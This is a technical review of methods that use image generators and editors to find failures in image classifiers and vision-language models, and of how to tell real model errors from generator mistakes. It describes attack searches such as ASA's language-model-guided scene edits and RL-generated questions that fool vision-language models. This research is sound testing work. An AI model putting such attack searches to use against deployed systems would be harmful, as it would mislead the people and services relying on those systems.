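In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) listed the conditions to test in advance, whereas Wiles and colleagues could find only conditions that the generator happened to draw. Their method, PromptAttack, fills in a template with a viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. For minivans this gave 18,720 combinations. They tested 1,230, chosen so that every combination of values for any three of the five properties appeared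 at least once. Stable Diffusion drew 16 images for each, and the search ranked the combinations by the classifier's median confidence in a wrong class, so that a few badly drawn images would not decide the result.

One of the strongest prompts was "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". VGG16, an older classifier, labelled 25 percent of the resulting images as snowplows, while the newer ConvNeXt-B did so for 1 percent. Metzen and colleagues point out that the images must mostly show minivans if another classifier recognises them. A third model, ViT-B/16, handled each change by itself but called 300 of 1,000 minivans snowplows when all the changes occurred together. This is probably because snowplows are often orange and surrounded by snow, and a rear view hides whether there is a plough at the front.

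Metzen and colleagues then picked 16 matching photographs from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images. VGG16 and ResNet-50 labelled eight of them as snowplows, and ConvNeXt-B labelled six. The set is tiny, but ConvNeXt-B failed at a much higher rate on the real photographs than on the generated ones. A low failure rate on generated images is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in the same conditions.

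Metzen and colleagues also checked that PromptAttack could find a known weakness. They built classifiers for cars and trucks with a deliberate flaw affecting one of 100 combinations of colour, background and car type, and PromptAttack identified the flaws with high accuracy. It worked much better with version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion than with two later versions, which they attribute to version 1.5 following prompts more faithfully. If a generator gets most of the images for some combination wrong, PromptAttack will report an error that the classifier didn't make. They say there is no reliable way to detect this without an independent source of correct labels, such as a person.

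### Editing real photographs

Starting from a labelled photograph makes it easier to separate the effect of an edit from the effect of the generator. In *LANCE* (2023), Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues use one model to caption the photograph and a language model to change a single element of the caption. The change may affect the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium, for example by turning a photograph into a sculpture. Stable Diffusion then redraws the photograph to match the new caption. A filter discards edits too close in meaning to the class name. The method doesn't use the target model's score to choose edits, so it doesn't favour edits that happen to make the label wrong.

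As a control, Prabhu and colleagues also passed each photograph through the generator with its caption unchanged. The table gives percentage accuracy on photographs from 15 ImageNet classes that classifiers often recognise by their surroundings.

| Classifier | Original photographs | Redrawn without an edit | Redrawn with an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
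| ConvNeXt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 48.3 |

Redrawing the images without editing them hardly changed the results, so the traces the generator leaves in any image it redraws don't explain the drop. Replacing a whole background could still introduce artefacts that a faithful copy lacks.

A more serious possibility is that some edits made the original label wrong. Fifteen people looked at a total of 50 edited images and judged the original label still plausible for 95 percent. Accuracy fell by only 4 to 8 percentage points, so images whose labels no longer fit could account for much of the drop if the classifiers had recognised most of those photographs before the edit. One edit turned a black howler monkey purple, although these monkeys are almost always black or red. Another replaced a typewriter with a stapler in a photograph labelled "space bar".

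The danger increases when the target model's score guides the search, as Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*. They used an evolutionary search to choose words from lists and fill in prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The resulting images fooled a ResNet-101 classifier 84.7 percent of the time, compared with 4.1 percent for plain prompts and 36.5 percent for words chosen at random from the same lists. The search favoured "green", "foggy", "stretching" and "wearing clothes", and few real animals fit all of these descriptions.

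Zhu and colleagues also rewarded prompts whose images CLIP scored as similar to the intended animal. When they removed that reward, ten volunteers' average rating of how clearly the images showed the animal fell from 8.1 to 3.3 out of 10. Without the reward, it was easier to find prompts whose images no longer showed the animal than prompts whose images showed it clearly but were misclassified.

### How Adversarial Scenario Attack works

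Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, combine a real starting photograph, as in LANCE, with a search driven by the target model's score. Their Adversarial Scenario Attack, or ASA, uses Gemma 4 E4B, a small language model that can also read images, to propose edits, and FLUX.2, an image editor, to carry them out. For a photograph x with label y, the score of an instruction p is the margin

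J(p) = max F_c(G(x, p)) − F_y(G(x, p)), taken over all classes c ≠ y,

where G(x, p) is the edited photograph and F_c is the target model's confidence in class c. If the model gives a dog 0.7 and its closest rival 0.2, the margin is −0.5. A positive margin means that the model's answer is wrong.

In each round, Gemma proposes one new background, one change of weather or atmosphere, and one change of material or colour. Its instructions rule out naming another class, replacing the object or asking for unnatural damage. Suppose that, for a photograph of a dog, a beach scores −0.6, fog −0.2 and a grey coat −0.4. Fog scores highest, so Gemma's next instructions are to try more specific kinds of fog and to avoid what the two losing edits had in common.

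A "greedy explorer" then tries combinations of edits, starting with the highest-scoring one and adding the others in order of score. If fog and a grey coat together score −0.1, the search keeps both. If adding the beach lowers the score to −0.3, it leaves the beach out. The best combination carries over to the next round, where a new edit can replace an old one of the same kind. This step can find failures that need several changes at once, such as the orange minivan in snow.

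When an edited image fools the target model, Gemma checks its plausibility by comparing it with the original. It checks whether the result fits the instruction, whether the main subject is still the same, and whether anything else has changed. If Gemma rejects the image, it gives a short reason, which the search uses in the next round. The attack ends when Gemma approves an image or after 100 queries to the target model.

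### Success rates and transfer

Song, Go and Jung used ASA to attack eight ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 photographs. Its success rate ranged from 77.9 percent on MambaVision to 97.7 percent on an adversarially trained Inception-v3. Against Swin, a widely used transformer, ASA succeeded 89.3 percent of the time, compared with 23.9 percent for the best of four earlier query-based attacks. The comparison is uneven because most attacks of that earlier kind may add only limited noise, whereas ASA can repaint the whole scene.

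Successful attacks needed an average of only 6 to 14 queries, and the first round alone can use five, so many attacks succeeded after very little searching. The classifiers may be that fragile, but the result would be the same if FLUX.2's edits were generally hard to recognise, or if the classifiers had already mislabelled some of the original photographs. LANCE's control, which redraws each photograph without an edit, would help to separate these explanations. The main results include neither that control nor the error rate on the original photographs.

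Images edited to fool Swin, ConvNeXt or Vision Mamba also caused errors in ten other classifiers that the search had never queried, 49 to 54 percent of the time on average. As with any transfer result, images that no longer showed their labeled class would have the same effect.

### Does one prompt work on other photographs?

Song, Go and Jung's most distinctive claim is that the prompts are reusable. They took prompts that had worked on one photograph and applied them, unchanged, to 50 new photographs of the same class. Doing this for 430 classes produced 21,500 new images per set of prompts. The table shows the percentage of these images that each classifier got wrong, for prompts found by attacking each of three models.

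| Classifier tested | Prompts found on Swin | Prompts found on ConvNeXt | Prompts found on Vision Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 36.7 | 36.9 | 34.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 33.8 | 34.6 | 31.5 |
| Vision Mamba | 40.6 | 40.8 | 39.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5 | 50.1 | 47.3 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 58.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |

This is better evidence than a single fooled image, because a lucky rendering of one photograph couldn't affect thousands of others. But the figures barely change across each row. Prompts found by attacking Swin worked no better on Swin than prompts found by attacking ConvNeXt. The search therefore seems to have found edits that make pictures harder for classifiers in general, rather than weaknesses specific to the model it attacked. Those edits might expose a weakness that ImageNet classifiers share, such as relying on backgrounds, or they might equally produce images that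 no longer show the class clearly.

The percentages also include errors that the edits didn't cause. Song, Go and Jung counted every edited image that a classifier got wrong, and don't mention excluding photographs it had already got wrong before editing. The ResNet-50 that Wiles and colleagues used misclassified 24 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. If the ResNet-50 in the table is similar, nearly half of its 49.5 percent could be mistakes it would have made without the edits.

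Comparing the attack with simpler versions of itself avoids part of this problem, since ordinary errors affect all versions. Without the three kinds of edit, the feedback and the combinations, prompts found on Swin had an average success rate of 31.1 percent across 11 classifiers. Restoring everything except the combinations raised this to 35.3 percent, and the full method reached 43.4 percent. The search adds something, but the scoring exaggerates how much, because whenever a version found no prompt for a class, all 50 photographs of that class counted as failed attacks. A version that finds prompts for fewer classes therefore scores lower, even if those prompts are just as reusable. Prompts from the full method can also combine three edits, which alters the image more.

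### Who checks the labels?

In ASA, Gemma both proposes the edits and checks whether the results are acceptable. If it misjudges whether an edit leaves the class intact, it may make the same mistake when it checks the image. The search makes such mistakes more common than they would be in a random sample, because it stops at the first misclassified image that passes Gemma's check. Song, Go and Jung designed the check to preserve labels, but they report no comparison with human labels in their main experiments. Like Huang and Tang, they otherwise relied on automatic measures of similarity and image quality.

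Changes of material and colour carry the clearest risk of making the original label wrong. ImageNet has a "wooden spoon" class, which excludes a steel version of the same spoon, and separate classes for red and grey foxes. Gemma's check requires the main subject to stay the same but allows its surface to change, so a red fox recoloured grey could pass. In LANCE, people found the original label plausible for 99 percent of the adjective edits, which is some reassurance, but that figure comes from only ten images, and no search had selected them for fooling a classifier.

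Gemma was also instructed not to name other classes, but between 0.9 and 6.5 percent of the scenarios named an ImageNet category, which could lead the editor to add that object to the picture. Song, Go and Jung sensibly don't count an attack as a success if the target model predicts that category.

Their rule covers only categories mentioned explicitly in a scenario. ImageNet has classes for scenery, including "seashore" and "alp". An instruction to put a dog on a sandy beach doesn't mention "seashore", so the rule misses that class, even though a classifier that outputs "seashore" correctly describes part of the picture. NatADiff's overlap prompts raised the same problem.

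### Searches aimed at vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images, so a test can vary the image, the question or both. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) varies the questions. It trains a model to generate questions that the target model gets wrong, with another vision-language model judging the answers. This method found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best simpler method. Because the images don't change, generator artefacts can't explain the errors, but the judge can still misjudge answers.

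*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) changes both the image and the question. To help locate the cause of a failure, it tests each changed image with the original question, and each changed question with the original image, before testing the two changes together. This ruled out 22.5 percent of the apparent joint failures. Human labels agreed with 88.8 to 94.6 percent of the failures that the automatic judge had confirmed, so even with a filter for changed answers, about 5 to 11 percent of the confirmed failures were not failures according to people.

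Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein avoid relying on generated images as evidence at all. *DASH* (2025), their method, looks for photographs in which a model claims to see an object that isn't there. It starts with 50 prompts per object from a language model, and adjusts the input to a diffusion model until it produces an image q that minimises

−log P("Yes" | q) − log(1 − D(q)).

The first term falls as the target model becomes more confident that the object is present, and the second falls as a separate object detector, D, becomes more confident that the object is absent. This search uses the target model's gradient, so q might contain a hidden pattern, but that hardly matters because q serves only as a query for similar photographs in a collection of web images. Augustin and colleagues keep a photograph only if the target model reports the object and the detector does not. They then look for similar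 photographs that cause the same mistake.

Across three models and 380 objects, the method found more than 950,000 photographs in over 19,000 groups. Some groups were unexpected, such as photographs of beads in which PaliGemma, one of the three models, wrongly reported a leopard. For PaliGemma, searching with generated images found 221,700 photographs, while using the language model's prompts directly as queries found 99,300. Generating images therefore exposed failures that the prompts alone missed.

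Augustin and colleagues checked 3,800 of the photographs themselves. The object was present in 5.2 percent, and another 7.8 percent were ambiguous, so at least 87 percent were mistakes by the target model. Other models made the same mistake on some of the photographs, at average rates ranging from 11 percent for Llama 3.2 to 60 percent for the most vulnerable model. After PaliGemma was trained on some of the photographs, its accuracy on a separate, human-checked set rose from 56.4 to 68.0 percent, but fell slightly on an older test of the same kind of error.

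## How often is the generator wrong rather than the model?

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used three kinds of generator to find images that fool classifiers. Across all experiments, two human raters confirmed the intended label on 634 of 1,819 misclassified images, or 35 percent. The rest include images on which the raters disagreed, so not all of them are generator errors. But a success rate based only on the classifier's outputs would have counted them all as classifier errors.

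Most measurements of this kind come from software testing, where a failure counts against a program only if the program should have been able to handle the input.

### Possible inputs with the wrong label

Raters can judge whether a generated image is a valid input for the task and whether it still has its intended label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A photograph of a car is therefore invalid for an animal classifier, while an unrealistic picture of a dog can be valid. Label preservation is a stricter condition, because the person must choose the intended label.

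A search in latent space can easily produce a valid image that no longer matches its original label. The generator learned from every class, so many of the points between a typical 5 and a typical 6 produce readable digits. A search that starts at a 5 can end among the 6s without ever producing an unreadable image. Even if the classifier then wrongly labels the 6 as a 3, the tester would be mistaken to record it as a misread 5.

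Riccio and Tonella tested five generators on classifiers for MNIST digits, ImageNet photographs and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs 32 pixels wide. Every search started from an image of a 5 or a pizza and ended at an image that the classifier misclassified. They collected 100 images per generator for each digit task and 20 for pizza. Two of 220 raters labelled each image, and the results exclude images on which they disagreed. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of images that were valid, then the percentage of valid images that kept their label.

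| Generator | What it changes | MNIST | House numbers | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Brightness and patches of pixels | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels, by adding noise | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | The latent vector | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | The generator's early layers | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | Strokes in a vector drawing | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

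Sinvad and Feature Perturbations are the two methods that use learned generators. Nearly all their MNIST images were readable digits, but more than 40 percent of those were no longer 5s. Of the 67 Sinvad images that both raters accepted as house numbers, only about six were still 5s.

Riccio and Tonella think Sinvad did badly because it lets the generator's internal values move outside the range seen in training, which Feature Perturbations prevents. This explanation fits the results for house numbers and pizza, but on MNIST, images from the two methods lost their intended labels about equally often.

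Some house numbers probably lost their label only because raters misread them. DLFuzz adds slight noise, yet half of its valid house numbers lost their label, and raters disagreed about more than a quarter of its images. Some of the original photographs may have been hard to read. Riccio and Tonella didn't have people label the unaltered photographs, so we can't subtract that effect.

### The same search with different generators

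Riccio and Tonella's five methods differ in both search algorithm and generator, so their results can't show which kind of generator is better. Maryam and colleagues used the same evolutionary search with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a GAN and Stable Diffusion. Each generator made 100 starting images per task, and the search altered their latent vectors for up to 250 rounds, skipping any starting image that the classifier already got wrong.

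The table covers the larger of two initial step sizes and shows how many of the misclassified images two raters confirmed as having the intended label. Disputed images count as unconfirmed, which makes these figures stricter than Riccio and Tonella's.

| Task | Classifier's accuracy | VAE | GAN | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.46% | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 95.20% | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
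| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 86.38% | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 75.00% | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 75.00% | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The search fooled the classifier from nearly every starting image, so the reported success rates were between 97 and 100 percent in all 15 cases. But the confirmed share ranged from 4 to 86 percent. A newer generator is not always a safer choice. Stable Diffusion did best on photographs and worst on digits, which are unlike the detailed colour images it was built to produce.

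*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) retests the same 2024 diffusion search and compares it with Mimicry, a GAN-based method, and HyNeA, a new diffusion method. Raters judged that images still matched their labels 46.3 percent of the time for the 2024 search, 28.7 percent for Mimicry and 78.7 percent for HyNeA. However, just 20 people gave usable answers, their agreement was only fair, and the figure for the 2024 search comes from four images.

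HyNeA's advantage over Mimicry is better supported, with 20 images from each. According to the study, Mimicry's images often lost their structure because GANs can struggle to preserve fine detail. But HyNeA uses the target model's gradient, so some of the failures it finds could depend on a fine pixel pattern that raters wouldn't notice.

### Why better classifiers produce worse examples

A collection of images that a model gets wrong also includes the generator's mistakes. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a method that edits images using language models and a diffusion model. In a random sample of 300 edited images, raters found only one that no longer matched its label. Of the images that a ResNet-18 classifier had misclassified, they accepted only 82.7 percent as valid.

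Simple arithmetic can produce a gap this large. Let b be the share of generated images that don't show the intended class, and e the target model's error rate on the images that do. If the model never gives the intended label to a bad image, the share of apparent failures caused by bad images is

b / (b + (1 − b) · e).

If one generated image in 300 is bad and the model gets one good image in 60 wrong, bad images cause 17 percent of the apparent failures, close to the rate in DILLEMA. If a better model gets only one good image in 600 wrong, that share rises to 67 percent with the same generator. One bad image in a sample of 300 is too little to estimate the rate of bad images precisely, but the share rises as the model improves whatever the exact rate is.

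A search can strengthen this effect. When real errors are rare near the starting image, the search has to make larger changes before the model's prediction changes. Larger changes are more likely to reach parts of latent space where the generator produces poor images or images of another class.

The best evidence comes from *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020), which introduced DeepJanus. Riccio and Tonella trained two digit classifiers of the same design on the same images, but gave one a poor learning rate. The good classifier reached 99.11 percent accuracy and the poor one 84.34 percent. DeepJanus then searched for digits just beyond the point where each classifier began to fail.

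People recognised the intended digit in 69 of 90 images that fooled the good classifier, and in 82 of 90 that fooled the poor one. They were also less confident about the recognisable digits that fooled the good classifier, averaging 0.46 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.52 for those that fooled the poor one. The digits that fooled the good classifier were slightly farther from a standard printed digit, with an average distance of 10.60 compared with 10.33.

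In a second experiment, Riccio and Tonella used roads for a simulated self-driving car and judged their validity by a written standard instead of human judgement. They counted a road as valid if its tightest bend had a radius of at least 47 feet, the American guideline for a car travelling at 15 miles per hour. The better driving system left its lane on 142 of the roads found by the search, and only one of those was valid. For the worse system, 56 of 229 were valid. DeepJanus builds its digits and roads from hand-written models, so neither experiment shows how often a learned generator would make mistakes.

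Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested one part of the explanation with a learned generator. They replaced each of a GAN's latent vectors w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where w̄ is the average latent vector and a smaller ψ keeps the search closer to it. Without this restriction, raters accepted 11 of 25 MNIST images as plausible examples of their class. With ψ at 0.6, they accepted 20 of 25. On CIFAR-10 the number rose from 13 to 17. Staying near the centre therefore seems to avoid some of the generator's mistakes, though the samples are small and the accepted digits were less varied. Merabishvili and colleagues didn't compare stronger and weaker classifiers.

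The other cases give mixed support. Zhao and colleagues' raters found digits less natural when the target was the better classifier, and Collins and colleagues found more artefacts when the large transformer ViT-H guided the search. But in Song and colleagues' experiment, people confirmed slightly more of the images made for the more accurate of two certified classifiers. In Maryam and colleagues' results, a much higher share of Stable Diffusion's images was confirmed on the tasks where the classifier was less accurate, but those tasks also suit Stable Diffusion better. The GAN's results show no relationship to the classifiers' accuracy.

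Maryam and colleagues also found no clear evidence that a larger initial step made images less valid or less likely to keep their label. They suggest that class labels or prompts, together with limits on the latent values, kept the generator producing sensible images. This doesn't rule out the distance explanation, since a search with small steps can also end far from where it began, but it shows that large steps don't necessarily make the images much worse.

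The pattern should also be weaker when small changes to an image are enough to fool the model. The 2020 study ran DLFuzz, which makes small changes to pixels, on both digit classifiers and found no significant difference in how far the resulting images lay from the standard digit. A guided diffusion attack could also fool an accurate model by hiding a noise pattern in an otherwise ordinary image. Raters would then keep confirming the images' labels however accurate the target model became.

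A fall in the confirmed share from one target model to the next is therefore weak evidence that the generator has become worse, because the newer model may have fewer errors left to find. For this reason, Riccio and Tonella regard it as a sign of adequate quality when a system fails only on inputs that people also find unreadable.

### Correcting for failures the search didn't cause

Even a failure with a confirmed label might have occurred without the search. To estimate how many would have, a tester can generate a second set of images from the same prompts without trying to fool the target model, then have people label the misclassified images in both sets. Suppose the results are as follows.

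| | Guided samples | Unguided samples |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misclassified by the target model | 600 | 200 |
| Misclassified, with the intended label confirmed | 450 | 120 |

Judged by the model's answers alone, the success rate would be 60 percent, but the confirmed rate is 45 percent. A rate of 12 percent would be expected without any search, so the search accounts for 33 points. Subtracting the uncorrected rates would give 40 points instead, because the generator's mistakes make up different shares of the sets produced with and without search.

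With 1,000 images in each set, the 33-point difference has a margin of about 4 points either way from sampling error alone. With 100 images in each set, the margin would be about 12 points.

The 12 percent estimates how often an ordinary image from this generator shows the intended class and the target model misclassifies it. The model's error rate in use could be higher or lower. Wiles and colleagues found that Imagen's ordinary images were easier to classify than real photographs, while the results from NatADiff suggest that classifiers mislabel about three in ten of Stable Diffusion's. The 12 percent also depends on the wording of the prompts.

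The figure also misses some of the model's errors. Raters in this example see only images that the model labeled differently from what the generator was asked to draw. If the generator was asked for a 5 but drew a 6, and the model answered "5", the model was wrong but no rater saw the image. Having people label a random sample of the images that the model appeared to get right would show roughly how common these errors are.

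Maryam and colleagues avoided the subtraction by starting only from images that the classifier got right, so every failure they counted appeared during the search. But discarding the other starting images can hide a large problem. The VAE's teddy bears were reconstructions of real photographs, and the classifier got 86 of 100 wrong before the search began. The search then fooled it on all 14 that remained, a success rate of 100 percent that leaves out the other 86. Nobody labelled those 86, so we can't tell whether the classifier or the blurry reconstructions caused the errors.

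Hidden noise patterns could still account for some of the 33 points, so the correction has to be combined with tests such as the defences Collins and colleagues tried.

### Can software replace the raters?

Labelling thousands of images is expensive, so many testers use an automatic check, usually a density model, which estimates how likely an image is under the training data. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, trained a VAE on the same images as the target classifier. A VAE reconstructs images better when they resemble its training data, so an image counts as valid if its reconstruction probability, p(x), is above a threshold.

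They added this measure to DeepXplore's search, which changes an image x by following the gradient of

J(x) + λ · p(x).

J is DeepXplore's original objective, which rewards wrong answers and the activation of many neurons. λ is the weight given to validity. The search keeps an image only if it causes an error and passes the threshold. The search produced 5.6 times as many valid images as DeepXplore alone on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on house numbers. The average time to find a valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7.

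Dola and colleagues used the same VAE to guide the search and to judge the results, without any human judges. For MNIST, they chose the threshold that best separated digits from pictures of clothing, so it may not separate well-formed digits from malformed ones.

Their estimate that 42 percent of the tests from three existing tools were invalid has the same weakness. The VAE rejected 36 to 46 percent of the digits DLFuzz made for three classifiers, and less than 1 percent of those it made for a fourth. A different density model, PixelCNN++, rejected all the DLFuzz digits. Riccio and Tonella showed DLFuzz's digits to human raters, who judged every digit they agreed on to be valid.

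Riccio and Tonella compared human judgements with Dola and colleagues' checker and with SelfOracle, another VAE-based checker, which sets its threshold from the reconstruction errors on ordinary training data. They report 78 percent agreement and call it a good match. But people rejected 26 of the images from the two learned generators, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, and both checkers accepted all 26. A checker that approved everything would have done at least as well on these generators' images. This is probably because the checkers and the generators learned from the same training data, so the checkers accept an image built from familiar features even if it makes no sense as a whole.

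The checkers also rejected many images that people could read. DeepXplore left some digits on a grey background, which never occurs in MNIST. SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 such images that people accepted, but it accepted all 18 that people rejected.

A density model can't check whether the label has been preserved either. If a search turns a 5 into a neat 6, the density model will give the image a high probability, which provides no grounds for rejecting it.

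Image-similarity scores don't catch all of the generator's errors. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) includes pixel distance among the validity checks that testers use. Merabishvili and colleagues applied strict limits on pixel distance and structural similarity before showing images to human raters, who still rejected 14 of the 25 digits made without the restriction on latent vectors.

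Scores for whole sets of images are more useful because they can help a tester choose a method's settings. The HyNeA study found a correlation of 0.82 between human ratings of realism and the Fréchet inception distance across different settings of a single method. However, the score doesn't identify which images are bad, and a realistic image can still have the wrong label.

Researchers can ask a language model or vision-language model whether a generated input fits its label. *XMutant* (2025) used both ChatGPT and human assessors to check the validity of altered film reviews. The best figures so far for images come from Duan and colleagues, who found that people rejected only about 5 to 11 percent of the failures an automatic judge had confirmed. Density checkers did far worse on latent-space images, though the tasks differ. An error rate of that size would still matter when real failures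 are rare, and a judge may misread the same images that the target model does.

Any such judge needs testing on images that a search has selected, because agreement with people on ordinary images is a poor guide to how well it will catch the generator's mistakes. In DILLEMA's random sample, a judge that accepted every image would have been right 299 times out of 300, but on the misclassified images it would have been right only 82.7 percent of the time.

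### Learning when a failure is spurious

A tester can look for conditions under which a test always fails, instead of checking inputs one at a time. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, call a failure spurious if it happens because the input breaks an assumption about how people will use the system. One example is an autopilot that can't climb while the pilot holds the aircraft's nose down.

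Their method generates many tests and records how badly each one fails. A single simulation can take a long time, so the method also trains models to predict the results and runs the real system only when a prediction is too uncertain. A rule-learning program then looks for simple conditions that separate passing from failing tests. For the autopilot, one rule predicts failure whenever the nose points steeply down and the throttle stays almost closed for the first 300 seconds.

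Across 16 test problems, the rules predicted whether a test would fail with an average accuracy of 83 percent. This figure doesn't measure how well the rules identify spurious failures, because a rule can describe a real fault just as accurately. Jodat and colleagues therefore took the rules whose conditions had always led to failure and checked them against outside knowledge. A network engineer approved all seven rules for a system that manages internet traffic. For the autopilot, they used the aircraft's handbook to confirm that 47 of 56 rules described spurious failures.

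One network rule that was new to the engineer predicted poor service once three classes of traffic together used more than 75 percent of their combined maximum. The engineer had no estimate for that limit, and inspecting the source code showed that those three classes had priority over the rest.

These systems take a small number of named numerical inputs, whereas an image classifier takes thousands of pixels, and a rule about single pixels would mean nothing to a person. The method would fit better with searches over named conditions, such as the viewpoints, colours and weather in PromptAttack. If every small minivan in heavy fog caused an error, someone could judge from a few of the pictures whether the vans were still visible, without labelling them all. A person would still have to make that judgment. Jodat and colleagues couldn't establish whether the nine remaining autopilot rules described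 impossible demands or real faults, so a tester who discarded them automatically might have thrown away the most important failures.

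## Are failures on the learned data manifold ordinary test errors?

A confirmed label can show that a model is wrong about a generated image, but not that the model would make such a mistake in use. The strongest argument that it would make one is based on the data manifold, the region where realistic inputs lie. If an image lies on the manifold and keeps its label, but the model misclassifies it, real data could have contained that image. The mistake is then an ordinary generalisation error, the kind a test set measures.

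The conclusion follows from the premises, but a generator only approximates the true manifold, so its images may not lie on it. A misclassified image can also lie on the true manifold but be so rare that no user ever encounters it.

### A dataset with a known manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, put the argument in precise form. Let p be the true distribution of images and labels, and let x be an image with label y. A changed version x̃, also on the manifold, is an on-manifold adversarial example if

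f(x̃) ≠ y and p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

The condition on p requires label preservation, with the true probabilities taking the place of human raters.

To find such images, Stutz and colleagues encoded x as a latent vector z and looked for the change ζ that maximises

L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with no coordinate of ζ larger than η.

L is the classifier's training loss, dec is the decoder, and η was 0.3. The search resembles the one Zhao and colleagues ran around a real digit, but it follows the gradient instead of sampling at random. To keep the label fixed, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class, using only images from that class.

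They also built a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold they knew exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. The program that draws the letters serves as the decoder, and its latent variables are the transformation settings, the typeface and the letter. The search changes only the transformation settings, so every image it produces could have been in FONTS and has no generator artefacts.

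Even here, the label may be wrong. FONTS letters can be rotated by up to 90 degrees in either direction, and an H on its side looks much like an I with serifs. The definition requires the label to be the most probable letter given the picture, and the letter that the program drew might not be. Few letters have this problem, so it is unlikely to affect the results much.

### On-manifold failures and test error

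Stutz and colleagues trained the same kind of network on between 250 and 40,000 images, five times at each size, and attacked 2,500 test images. As the number of training images grew, the test error rate and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell together, most clearly on FONTS and on handwritten digits from EMNIST.

Better-trained networks did not resist every attack, however. The success rate of an ordinary noise attack on the same networks barely changed with test error, except when the networks had gone through adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues explain the difference by showing that noise attacks leave the manifold. For each noisy letter, they searched for the closest image that the FONTS program could draw, and almost always recovered the original test image. The noise had therefore moved the image almost at right angles to the manifold. This makes sense for a well-trained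 classifier, whose loss hardly changes along the manifold and rises fastest in directions away from it.

The link was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to their generators, whose images were not close enough to real errors. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that the classifier sorted by gender, most of the generated failures weren't realistic.

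Yet on CelebA the attack still succeeded less often as the classifier's test error fell. If the correlation holds for unrealistic faces, it can't show that the images in the other experiments are real errors. The same problem arose when Stutz and colleagues used one generator for all classes. Some images crossed into another class, even with η reduced to 0.1, but the success rate still tracked test error.

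The manifold argument is therefore convincing for FONTS, where the search can't leave the manifold, and plausible for simple digits. With a learned generator, "on the manifold" only means that the generator can produce the image. It doesn't mean that real data could contain the image, which is harder to judge as images become more complex.

This gap largely disappears when the target model is a detector of AI-generated images, because a detector has to handle a generator's outputs in use, artefacts included. If it classifies one as a real photograph, that is a real error, however odd the picture looks. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) describes fine-tuning such detectors on 6,000 on-manifold failures.

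### How close is the nearest error?

A test set measures what fraction of the data a model gets wrong, while a search around an input measures the distance to the nearest mistake. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz et al., 2018) showed that a model can get almost none of the data wrong and still have a mistake near every input.

"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network on random points from two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, to tell which sphere a point came from. The spheres are the data manifold, so the correct label of every point on them is certain. The network made no errors on 20 million random points, but a search restricted to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were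 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved an upper limit on this distance that applies to any model. Let E be the set of points on the inner sphere that the model gets wrong, μ the share of the sphere that E covers, and d the average distance from a random point on the sphere to E. A known theorem in geometry shows that, for a given μ, d is largest when E is a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. The value of d for a cap is therefore the limit for every model with the same μ.

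Let the cap contain the points whose first coordinate is greater than α/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. When n is large, a single coordinate closely follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The share of the sphere inside the cap is therefore the share of a standard normal distribution that lies above α, which means that

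α = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

Here Φ⁻¹(q) is the value below which a share q of the standard normal distribution lies. A random point's first coordinate is close to 0, so the point has to move about α/√n to reach the cap. The average distance is therefore at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n.

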